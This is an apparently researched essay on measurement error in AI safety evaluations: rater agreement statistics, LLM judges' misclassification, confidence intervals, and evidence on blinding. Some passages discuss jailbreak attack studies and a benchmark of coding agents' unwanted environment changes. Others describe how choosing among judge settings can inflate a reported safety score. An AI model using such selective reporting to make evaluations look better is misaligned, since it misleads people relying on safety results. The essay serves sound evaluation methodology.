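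*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used three small open-weight models to judge medical answers, including whether an answer told the patient to see a doctor. OLMo's judgments showed that patients who left out details got this advice more often than patients who were careful about them, while Qwen's judgments of the same answers showed that they got it less often. Both results were statistically significant. The average kappa between judges was only 0.118, which was a good reason for suspicion in this study, but it took a separate comparison for each judge to show that they disagreed about the direction of the effect.

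### What recent papers report

Researchers have dealt with the paradox in very different ways, and they often publish enough figures for readers to work out what the raters agreed on.

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to summarise Reddit posts about harms from AI, and two annotators checked whether each of 100 summaries was factual. Rowe and colleagues report 92% agreement, a kappa of 0.29 and an AC1 of 0.91. They attribute the low kappa to the paradox and conclude that the annotators were consistently reliable. But the figures imply that ten summaries were rejected by at least one annotator, and only two of those by both. The annotators agreed on what most good summaries looked like, but there's little sign that they agreed on what made a summary bad.

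*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) omits kappa because it drops sharply when most items get the same label. In one of the paper's checks, two annotators agreed on 184 of 200 pairs of answers (92%), with an AC1 of 0.918. They judged 183 of those 184 pairs equivalent. Omitting kappa is easier to defend here because the aim was to show that the pairs were equivalent, and agreement on the common label is evidence of that. The same argument doesn't work for a study that needs raters to detect rare harm.

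*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of unwanted actions by coding agents, compared LLM judges with a majority vote of three people on 200 runs. One question was whether the agent had made needless changes to its computing environment, such as installing packages. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human majority on 92.5% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 98%, but kappa was −0.01 for both. The paper attributes the low kappas to the same paradox, since violations were rare.

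That explains why kappa is so sensitive here, but the judges' agreement with the humans is worse than the explanation suggests. Only one set of counts fits the published figures for both judges: the human majority flagged one run, and neither judge flagged it, while Gemini flagged 14 others and Claude flagged three. A judge that called every run clean would have agreed with the humans 99.5% of the time. Gemini, which produced the benchmark's published violation rates, flagged 7% of runs, compared with 0.5% for the humans. The humans may have missed some violations, especially since disagreements were concentrated in runs with very long logs, but these labels provide no evidence that Gemini can detect this kind of violation.

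In Liu and colleagues' study, two judges agreed 97.6% of the time on whether an answer suggested lab tests or a specialist, but their kappa was 0.000. Another pair agreed slightly less often, 96.2% of the time, but had a kappa of 0.375, so raw agreement would have ranked the pairs in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues took the low kappas to mean that the judges didn't share a view of which answers belonged in the rare category, which seems right for the first pair.

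Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy, proposed in a 1990 companion paper, is to report agreement on each label separately. In the invented example, positive agreement is 2 × 20/(2 × 20 + 60), or 40%, and agreement on "safe" is 97%. These two figures are more informative than any single coefficient, although they too stay the same when all the disagreements go one way. The four raw counts take up no more space and let a reader calculate everything above.

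### Which intraclass correlation?

Researchers usually report an intraclass correlation (ICC) for scores on a scale, but Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss showed in 1979 that several statistics go by this name. An *agreement* ICC counts differences in severity between raters as error, while a *consistency* ICC leaves them out. Either can describe the reliability of one rater's scores or of the average over $k$ raters.

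The choice matters a great deal. Suppose that real differences between responses make up 30% of the variance in single ratings, severity makes up another 30%, and the remaining 40% is everything else. The same data then give four answers:

| | One rater | Average of three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Consistency | 0.43 | 0.69 |

The consistency form of the ICC is relevant when the same raters score every model, and the agreement form is relevant when the evaluator uses a fixed threshold or different raters for each model. If every response has its own set of raters, the data can't separate rater severity from the rest of the error, so only the agreement form is available. In the study of three psychiatrists, severity seemed to make up more than half of the variance in scores for boundaries. If so, switching to the consistency form would at least double the ICC of 0.087,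 though the result would probably still be low.

The columns of the table are connected by the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$ICC_k = \frac{k \cdot ICC_1}{1 + (k-1) \cdot ICC_1}$$

For example, an ICC of 0.269 for one rater becomes 0.807/1.538, or 0.525, for the average of three. Averaging makes the measurement more precise without making the raters more consistent, so the higher figure applies only if the study uses the average of three. If three people rate a small sample to check reliability and one person then rates the rest, the lower figure is the right one for most of the data.

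The labels researchers attach to these numbers are conventions. For kappa, the most common come from Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called 0.21–0.40 "fair", 0.61–0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. The teaching text *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prefers Douglas Altman's version, which labels the top band "very good", and describes both versions as only a guide.

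Many researchers have also applied Landis and Koch's bands to AC1, which Vach and Gerke say they shouldn't do. In the invented example, using the bands this way would change "fair" agreement to "almost perfect" agreement without changing a single label. Cut-offs for the ICC also differ, with a value of 0.45 rated "fair" in Cicchetti's 1994 guidelines and "poor" in Terry Koo and Mae Li's 2016 guidelines. None of these bands accounts for the size of the effect a study is trying to measure.

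### Similar responses lower the coefficient

The ICC rises when the responses being rated differ widely, just as a benchmark looks more reliable when the systems it compares differ widely. If the variance from real differences between responses is 0.3 and the error variance is 0.4, the consistency ICC is 0.43. If the evaluator keeps only borderline responses and the real variance falls to 0.1, the ICC falls to 0.20 even if the raters make the same errors as before, an effect psychometricians call range restriction.

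Kappa's prevalence paradox is largely the same phenomenon. The variance of a yes-or-no label is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when half the responses are harmful and 0.0475 when 5% are. Safer models therefore leave less variation for raters to agree about, so kappa can fall when the models improve even if the raters are no worse.

For *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims, so that the correct verdict on every claim was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which claims each answer contained. On the 180 answers with usable output, 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong.

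Zhu then calculated KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the items on a test rank the people who take it. Here the answers play the part of the people:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of checklist items, $p_j$ is the share of answers that pass item $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. The result was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore also have scored a mediocre 0.52, so the figure does not measure the judge's reliability.

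The near-identical figures are partly due to luck. Random errors would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but Claude's errors clustered within answers and questions, which raised it again. Zhu's simulations are stronger evidence. They fixed the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

Two other borrowed statistics failed in a similar way. When an answer needed at least five of the ten claims to pass, Claude's pass-or-fail decisions were correct 92.8% of the time. A dependability index from generalizability theory was 0.60 for Claude's verdicts and 0.54 for the correct verdicts. The Livingston–Lewis method, which estimates how accurately a test classifies people, gave 0.81 for Claude's verdicts and 0.78 for the correct ones. That method treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger set, so it counts the luck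 of which claims were on the checklist as error. This makes sense for an exam, but an evaluator auditing a judge needs to know whether the judge applied this particular checklist correctly.

All three statistics use one judge with one prompt, so they have what Brennan calls the problem of one. Zhu proposes using correct labels or varying the judge's instructions, and printing each coefficient next to the value that error-free verdicts would give. With correct labels, an evaluator can also report error rates directly, which is much more useful than reporting a coefficient of 0.52. Claude accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected only 0.1% of those present.

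The study covers one judge and rather artificial answers, and it didn't measure the effect of rewording the instructions. But its main argument is algebraic and doesn't depend on the model. Part of the argument also applies to an ICC across several judges, which reflects how the judges differ but still depends on how varied the responses are. Zhu therefore objects to a published rule that a reliability below 0.7 means a model lacks the basic ability to judge.

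### From single responses to a gap between models

An ICC computed over single responses measures how reliably raters distinguish those responses, so it can overstate or understate how reliably their ratings measure a difference between models.

Suppose one rater scores 1,000 responses from each of two models, and the ICC is only 0.20. If the rest of the variance is random error, nearly all of it averages out. The standard error of the gap between the models' mean scores is $\sqrt{2/1000}$, or about 0.045 standard deviations, so a gap of 0.2 standard deviations would be more than four standard errors from zero. The rater's scores could therefore distinguish the models even though the score for any particular response would be unreliable.

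Suppose two judges have an ICC of 0.90, with half of the responses coming from each model. Judge 1 then becomes 0.1 standard deviations stricter on model A and 0.1 more lenient on model B, while Judge 2 does the reverse. The ICC falls only to 0.88, because these shifts are small compared with the differences between individual responses. But the two judges' estimates of the gap between the models are now 0.4 standard deviations apart.

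## When do rater errors inflate a difference between models, and when do they hide it?

Random mistakes by raters usually make the difference between two models look smaller than it is. Mistakes that affect one model more than the other can enlarge the difference, hide it or reverse it. Error bars that leave out variation between raters don't change the estimate, but they can make a difference that comes from the choice of rater look statistically certain.

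### Random error and Cohen's d

Suppose model B's responses are on average half a point more harmful than model A's, and the true scores within each model have a standard deviation of one point. Cohen's d is then 0.50. If a rater adds random error to every score, the errors average out and the gap stays at about half a point. But the errors also spread the scores out, and Cohen's d divides the gap by that spread, so d falls below 0.50.

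The amount of shrinkage depends on reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between responses. If reliability is 0.27, the total variance is 1/0.27, or 3.7, and the standard deviation is 1.92 points. Cohen's d drops to 0.5/1.92, or 0.26. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives the general formula:

$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

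Averaging three such raters would raise the reliability to about 0.53 and the observed d to 0.36.

The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to which model wrote a response and equally large for both models. It also needs a reliability calculated within each model, because Cohen's d uses the spread of scores within each model. A reliability calculated across all the models together will be too high, because it also counts the differences between them. As with the ICC, differences in raters' severity count as error only when different raters score different responses.

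In the simulations in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, group differences followed this kind of formula closely, except when the underlying relationship was so strong that the groups' scores were no longer normally distributed. The pattern was weaker in the real data in *What you see is not what you get*, which compared observed group differences with estimates that allow for measurement error. Reliability only weakly predicted the relative size of the discrepancy (r = −0.29), and a few extreme cases seemed to drive even that correlation. One possible reason is that real errors often differ between groups, while the formula assumes they don't.

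Reliability can be low without the measured effect shrinking much. It also falls when the members of each group resemble one another (range restriction), and *Unreliable Yet Still Replicable* points out that experimenters usually want them to. In the example above, the error variance is 2.7. If the true standard deviation within each model were half a point instead of one, the same rater's reliability would fall from 0.27 to 0.08, but the observed d would rise slightly, from 0.26 to 0.29, because the total spread would be smaller.

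More data can compensate for random error. Ellis calculates that a study needs 42 subjects to have an 80% chance of detecting a true d of 0.80 if the test is perfectly reliable, and 388 if its reliability is 0.10. The larger study would still underestimate d unless the researcher divides the observed d by the square root of the reliability.

Random error can also inflate published effects if researchers report only significant ones. Suppose the true difference between models A and B is d = 0.50, and many teams each compare 25 responses per model using ratings with a reliability of 0.27. The expected estimate is 0.26 with a standard error of about 0.28, so a team needs an estimate of roughly 0.55 or more to reach significance. About one team in seven would get such an estimate, and those teams' estimates would average about 0.7.

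### Equal misclassification

For yes-or-no labels, the errors are missed harm and false alarms. If $p$ is the true harmful-response rate, the measured rate is

$$p_{\text{measured}} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, the false alarms partly cancel in the subtraction and the gap becomes

$$\text{measured gap} = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times \text{true gap}$$

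If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 on both models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 0.7 (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). True rates of 10% and 20% appear as 17% and 24%, so a gap of 10 points shrinks to 7. The evaluator would need about 2.6 times as many responses to detect it with the same power. A judge that guesses at random removes the gap entirely, and one that does worse than guessing reverses it.

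Both measured rates in this example are too high, even though the gap between them is too small. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The judge here would overstate any rate below one third, which includes the harmful-response rates of most modern models under ordinary testing. An evaluator who sees that a judge overstates harm may wrongly conclude that it also overstates the difference between models.

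When harm is rare, rater errors distort the ratio between two models' harm rates more than the gap between them. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives an example from medical record-keeping, with true event rates of 10% and 5%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The gap shrinks by only 15%, from 5 percentage points to 4.25, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.46. The ratio falls because imperfect specificity adds false alarms to both rates. Without false alarms, equal sensitivity would scale both rates down by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged.

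In simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, the median estimate of the odds ratio for infection was at most 3% off when specificity was perfect and sensitivity was equal. In the scenarios with a specificity of 0.99, it was 8% to 38% too high, so even this small loss of specificity made the vaccine look less effective than it was.

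False alarms from LLM judges can also hide differences between AI systems. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers inserted errors into records of medical AI agents at work and asked LLM judges to find them. If 1% of real records contained a fault, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct, rising to 63% if 5% did. These figures imply that the judge flags faulty records about 33 times as often as sound ones. Even so, it would flag an agent that made dangerous errors in 2% of cases only about 24% more often than one that made them in 1%.

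A judge that refuses to answer can also shrink the measured gap between models. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, used the model Fanar as one of its judges, and Fanar's safety filter disproportionately refused to judge responses that violated human rights. Suppose a judge refuses to judge half of the harmful responses and labels everything else correctly. If the evaluator drops the unjudged responses, two models with true harmful response rates of 10% and 20% will have measured rates of 5.3% and 11.1%.

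Epidemiologists call misclassification "non-differential" when it is equal across groups, and they expect it to pull effects towards zero. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes this in clinical trials that divide patients into those who responded to a treatment and those who didn't, much as an evaluator might label every model output above a certain harm score harmful. Misclassification led to a clear underestimate of the treatment effect in both of the paper's case studies.

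The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes that the rule has exceptions. The rule also holds only on average, so chance can still push the estimate the other way in a small study. Most importantly, using the same judge for both models doesn't guarantee equal error rates, because the models may write different kinds of harmless responses, and some kinds are easier to mistake for harmful ones.

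### Unequal misclassification

Suppose two models both give harmful responses 10% of the time. The judge's sensitivity is 0.8 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for model A and 0.85 for model B, perhaps because B's refusals discuss the dangerous subject at length or because B's style makes the judge more likely to label harmless responses as harmful. The measured rates are 12.5% and 21.5%, and the nine-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

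The same errors can do different things to a real gap, depending on which model they favour. Sensitivity is 0.8 throughout this table:

| True rate, A | True rate, B | Specificity, A | Specificity, B | Measured rate, A | Measured rate, B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 12.5% | 21.5% | 9 points |
| 10% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 12.5% | 28% | 15.5 points |
| 10% | 20% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 21.5% | 20% | −1.5 points |

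When both models have the same true rate $p$, the false gap is

$$p\,(\text{sens}_B - \text{sens}_A) + (1-p)\,(\text{spec}_A - \text{spec}_B)$$

When 10% of each model's responses are truly harmful, a difference in specificity changes the measured gap nine times as much as an equal difference in sensitivity. If the judge had caught a share of B's harmful responses 10 percentage points higher than A's, and had wrongly flagged both models' harmless responses at the same rate, the false gap would have been only one point.

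At a harmful-response rate of 5%, a difference of 1.8 percentage points in the rater's specificity between the two models would be enough to produce the whole 1.67-point gap that Anthropic reported between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Nothing suggests that this happened, but ruling it out would be expensive. With specificity around 95%, an evaluator would need human labels for roughly 2,300 harmless responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

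Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a judge's misses and false alarms balance. If 10% of responses are harmful and a judge labels 96% of all responses correctly, the measured harmful rate is 6% if every error is a miss and 14% if every error is a false alarm. Two equally safe models could therefore score eight points apart under a judge that is 96% accurate on both.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) shows that a judge's prompt can change the balance between lenient and strict errors. LLM judges deciding whether answers were correct were 96.6% accurate with a basic prompt and 96.0% accurate with a long one containing examples, but the lenient share of errors fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. That works out to about 330 lenient and 76 strict errors with the basic prompt, and 249 and 226 with the long one. The basic prompt would therefore have overstated the share of correct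 answers by about two percentage points, while the less accurate long prompt would have got it almost exactly right because its lenient and strict errors nearly cancelled out.

Judges also differ in which kind of error they make more often. In *UDHRBench*, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed more violations than they wrongly flagged in every configuration, while ChatGPT did the opposite.

### What 6,642 human labels show about judges

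*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the most direct test of whether judges make different errors on different models and attacks. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and put them to four open-weight models, using five attack methods. Some methods ask once and some ask thousands of times, and one uses a judge's verdicts to improve the attack as it goes along. People then scored responses from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The final dataset has 6,642 labels. (The paper's introduction gives 6,442, but the counts add up to the higher number.)

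StrongREJECT, an LLM judge, had flagged all of these responses as harmful, but the human raters found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. Only 22% of the judge's flags in this dataset were therefore correct. (The paper swaps the harmful and harmless percentages.) The human standard wasn't especially strict, since a response could count as harmful even if it complied only partly or its instructions wouldn't have worked.

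The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the responses, chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack. Three of the judges had accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%, where guessing would give 50%. On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the factor that shrinks a gap is twice the accuracy minus one. These three judges would therefore shrink a real difference to 2%, 8% and 18% of its size.

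Changing the judges' thresholds wouldn't have fixed this. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, the area under the curve for one judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. This is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Accuracy also varied with the model and the attack. For plain requests, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. This fits unequal misclassification, but the evidence for any one pair is weak. The balanced set has about 137 responses per combination, so a 13-point difference is barely larger than chance would easily produce, and the researchers picked it out as an example. The accuracies also combine sensitivity and specificity, so they can't show how large a false gap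 the judge would have created.

Attack methods that make more attempts per request give the judge more chances to record a false success, because researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any attempt. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, and its errors are independent. With one attempt per request, false alarms add at most 0.1 percentage points to the success rate. With 1,000 attempts that all produce harmless responses, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100%.

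One of the five methods made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. This adjustment makes sense for an evaluator who stops at the first flagged response. An evaluator who collects more can be more confident that at least one is harmful. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, five flagged responses to the same request have a 71% chance of including a harmful one. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request.

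They also found that responses didn't become more harmful as the attacks progressed, which suggests that much of the optimisation produced no extra harm. But they labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, which they acknowledge probably filtered out many early refusals. Harmfulness may therefore have looked high from the start partly because of how they chose the sample.

That selection is the study's main limitation, and it most affects the "coin flip" in the title. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses. StrongREJECT flags 100 of them, of which 20 are harmful, and the other 900 are plain refusals. A second judge correctly flags 12 of the 20 harmful responses, wrongly flags 40 of the 80 harmless ones, and flags none of the refusals. Its accuracy is 55% on a sample of the responses StrongREJECT flagged, balanced equally between harmful and harmless, but 95% on all 1,000 responses.

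The study shows that judges are bad at sorting out another judge's mistakes, but they may still do better than chance across all the responses an attack produces. Its finding about inflated success rates holds up better. In the example, the second judge is 95% accurate but reports a harmful-response rate of 5.2% when the true rate is 2%. However, nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had judged harmless, so the study can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed. The study's correction can only lower a success rate, and if StrongREJECT missed more harm from some attacks than from others, the true ranking could differ from the corrected one.

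Using a panel of judges didn't solve the problem. Averaging the judges' scores produced no clear correlation with the human ratings, and on several requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. When the other judges had all mislabelled a response, three of the four judges were right only 17% to 30% of the time. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed above 50%. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the human labels, since a wrong label makes every correct judge look wrong. (In a check of 90 assignments, the researchers agreed with the hired labellers 95% of the time.)

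Panels do better when the judges make different mistakes. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* combined six judges and improved discrimination between faulty and sound records from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85, a modest gain for six times the work.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also offers a subset of 41 requests on which the judges were right 70% of the time on average. Using this subset would reduce judge errors, but evaluators would learn less about subtle harms, such as propaganda, because it keeps only the harms that judges recognise easily.

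### Error bars that leave out the judge

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, a property statisticians call coverage. If the interval allows for the choice of items but not the choice of judge, its coverage is too low, and adding items makes it worse. The invented study of ten systems illustrates this. When one randomly chosen judge scores two systems on $n$ items, the variance of the gap is

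$$\frac{2 \times (10 + 40)}{n} + 2 \times 2$$

The first term is noise from the items and the residual. The second comes from the judge reacting differently to the two systems, and it doesn't depend on $n$. An evaluator who counts only the first term gets these results:

| Items | Reported interval | Actual coverage | Chance that two equal systems differ "significantly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ± 6.2 points | 90% | 10% |
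| 100 | ± 2.0 points | 62% | 38% |
| 1,000 | ± 0.6 points | 24% | 76% |

With 1,000 items, the evaluator would usually report a difference between two equally safe systems. The estimated gap would be no more biased on average than with ten items, but the interval would be narrower and would center near the gap this judge perceives instead of the true gap of zero.

Messing found the same pattern in simulations of a single average score. With one prompt, one judge and one temperature, the confidence intervals contained the true score 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% of the time with 2,000. Averaging over several prompts, and counting their variance, brought this coverage to about 52%. Adding several judges raised it to about 84%, and adding several temperatures restored it to the nominal level.

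Messing made the three sources of variation equally large in this simulation so that each step would be visible. The effects on real data were smaller but still serious. Ordinary intervals had 80% coverage on the safety test and 49% for ratings of political ideology, while the full intervals had 93% coverage on both. In the April 2026 version of the paper, the ordinary standard errors are 43% too low on the safety test and 57% too low on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The latest version gives a range of 53–70%.

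These results don't apply directly to a gap between models, because they include severity and leave out the rater-by-model interaction. Intervals for a gap could be better or worse than these, depending on how large the interaction is.

### Choosing among judge settings

The cases so far assume that the evaluator picked a judge without knowing what result it would give. An evaluator who tries several settings and reports the most favourable result can turn the same variation into a bias. With Zhang's 12 prompts, for instance, an evaluator could have reported any of 12 gaps between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1, from 10 to 32 points.

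Messing estimates the size of this bias. If a developer tries $K$ configurations and reports the best, the expected gain is the standard deviation between configurations times the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (about 1.54 when $K = 10$). In a simulation based on the safety test, ten tries added about six percentage points to a model's safety score. In the ideology simulation, requiring an average over eight prompts reduced the gain by only 12%, while requiring three judges reduced it by 30%, because most of the variation came from the judges.

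Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often the choice of labelling model and prompt changes a conclusion. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, using 18 language models and at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. For example, they compared how often right-wing economic statements appeared in Conservative and Labour manifestos. A comparison of two models' harmful-response rates has the same form.

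For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one showed a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3%. These rates are high partly because there were at least 90 combinations, so each needed to be wrong only occasionally. With only the seven best models, a false difference was still possible for about 70% of hypotheses.

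The results for a researcher who picks a combination in good faith are more informative. This table compares GPT-4o, which had the lowest overall error rate, with labels assigned at random:

| | GPT-4o | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where human labels showed none | 26% | 8% |
| Missed a difference that human labels showed | 32% | 93% |
| Found a significant difference in the wrong direction | 4% | 4% |

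Random labels obscure nearly all real differences and produce few false ones, as the formula for equal misclassification predicts. GPT-4o's labels produced false differences three times as often as random labels did, even though they were far more accurate, so its errors probably fell unequally on the two groups of texts. Some of these false differences were borderline cases, because "no difference" only meant that the human labels gave a p-value above 0.05. When that p-value was just above 0.05, the rate of false differences approached 70%.

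High accuracy reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but didn't eliminate it. On one task, labels with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and sensitivity) of 93% led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Agreement between human annotators didn't predict the risk. Baumann and colleagues had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, so these error rates come from relatively clear cases.

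Current judges would probably do better, since the models date from 2025 or earlier and the risk fell from about 50% for the smallest to 31% for the best. But the improvement was already slowing among the larger models. It was also much easier to get the direction of a difference right than its size. When GPT-4o's labels correctly identified a difference, the estimated size was off by 41% on average and came within 10% of the true value in only 2.7% of cases.

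## Does it matter whether raters know which model they are rating?

A rater who knows which model wrote a response may score it more leniently if they expect that model to be safe. This would be a rater-by-model interaction, so it would bias the measured difference between two models however many responses the rater scored. The usual precaution is blinding, which means not telling raters which model wrote each response. Blinding has been an established principle in medical trials since about 1950, and medical researchers have tried to measure what happens without it.

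### Two assessors for the same patients

Suppose a trial compares a new wound dressing with an old one, and a nurse decides whether each wound has healed. An unblinded nurse knows which dressing the patient had. To find out whether this matters, researchers can have blinded and unblinded nurses judge the same patients in the same trial. If the two groups find different treatment effects, the difference must come from the assessment. Comparing trials that used blinded nurses with trials that didn't is a weaker test, because those trials would also differ in their patients and general quality.

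Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, analysed 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, that used both blinded and unblinded assessors. Most of the outcomes needed judgement, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's angina was. For each trial, they calculated one odds ratio from the blinded assessments and another from the unblinded ones (the odds of failure with the new treatment divided by the odds in the control group). On average, the unblinded odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one, an exaggeration of 36%. For example, if treatment failed in half of the control patients and blinded assessors saw failure in 33% of the treated patients, unblinded assessors would typically have seen failure in 24% of the treated patients.

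The unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the groups that got the new treatment. If they had recorded 18% fewer in both, they would have differed only in overall severity, and the ratio between the groups' failure rates would have stayed the same. Their extra leniency towards treated patients is an interaction between blinding and treatment, and it made the treatments look better than they were.

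Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and most of their disagreements cancelled out. Changing the unblinded verdict on a median of 3% of patients would have removed this bias.

Safety tests are at least as sensitive, because harmful responses are rare. Suppose models A and B each give 50 harmful responses out of 1,000. An unblinded rater labels every response correctly, except that they pass 17 of A's borderline harmful responses because A has a good reputation. A's measured rate is then 3.3% and B's is 5%. Mislabeling less than 1% of the responses has created a false gap of 1.7 points, yet the rater's kappa with a perfect blinded rater would still be 0.90.

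Two further reviews used the same design for other kinds of outcome. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, covered 16 trials that used rating scales. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2014), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, covered trials that measured how long it took for something to happen. The three reviews found these average exaggerations:

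| Outcome | Measure of the effect | Exaggeration | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Odds ratio | 36% | 4% to 57% |
| Rating scale | Difference in standard deviations | 68% | 14% to 230% |
| Time until an event | Hazard ratio | 27% | 7% to 43% |

The biases were about the same size for rating scales and yes-or-no outcomes, though these percentages make rating scales look much worse. On rating scales, unblinded assessors added 0.23 standard deviations to an effect that blinded assessors put at 0.34, an increase of 68%. The same 0.23 would exaggerate a large effect of 0.8 by only 29%. For yes-or-no outcomes, a standard conversion turns the odds-ratio bias of 0.64 into about 0.25 standard deviations.

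The direction of the bias seems to depend on what the assessors expect. One trial in the 2012 review compared a new pill for an eye infection with an intravenous version of the same drug, and the unblinded assessors favoured the older intravenous version. The 2014 review also found special situations where unblinded assessors favoured the control treatment by a similar amount. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore advise against using the average bias they found as a correction factor. In a safety test, unblinded raters might favour their own company's model, or be harsher on it to avoid seeming biased.

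Some of the measured bias may come from differences in how the assessors examined patients, rather than from the lack of blinding. In the rating-scale trial with the largest bias, which compared two fillers for facial wrinkles, the blinded assessors looked at photographs, while the unblinded assessors were the treating doctors, who looked at the patients. The doctors found an effect of 1.57 standard deviations and the blinded assessors found 0.47. Part of that gap could come from using photographs. In the six trials where both groups used the same type of examination, the average bias was only 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero, compared with 0.30 in the other ten. Hróbjartsson and colleagues conclude that the type of examination didn't seem to influence their result. That is possible because the intervals overlap, but the data are also compatible with the lack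 of blinding causing much less bias than the overall estimate.

The wrinkle trial also shows why rater agreement is a poor substitute for blinding. Its scale had a reported intraclass correlation of 0.87, which is good by most guidelines.

### A larger study with no average difference

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) found a different result in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. Their study, known as MetaBLIND, compared blinded and unblinded trials within each of 142 meta-analyses, which combine trials of similar treatments. Across 397 trials with subjective outcomes judged by an observer, the average ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18. Bias was not clearly greater for outcomes that left more to the observer's judgement. Hróbjartsson also helped to conceive this study, so the conflict isn't between rival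 groups of researchers.

Differences between the trials could have hidden a real bias. For example, trials run under everyday conditions may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller treatment effects, which would offset any exaggeration by unblinded assessors. MetaBLIND also had to leave out fields where every trial is blinded, and those may be the fields where blinding matters most. Blinding may also have failed in some trials that reported it. On the other hand, Moustgaard and colleagues point out that unblinded trials tend to have other weaknesses, which should normally make blinding look more important than it is.

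The trials with two sets of assessors are also unusual, because most tested surgery or another procedure and nearly all had highly subjective outcomes. If unblinded assessors favoured the new treatment by the full 36% in a fifth of ordinary trials and were neutral in the rest, the average ratio would be 0.91, well inside MetaBLIND's interval. The 36% figure would then be right for trials where assessors have strong expectations, and MetaBLIND's finding would be right for trials in general.

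The averages may be closer than they look. The 2012 interval runs from 0.43 to 0.96, so both studies are compatible with an average exaggeration between 4% and 14%. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) pooled three reviews of within-trial comparisons in *The impact of blinding on trial results* and found an exaggeration of 14%.

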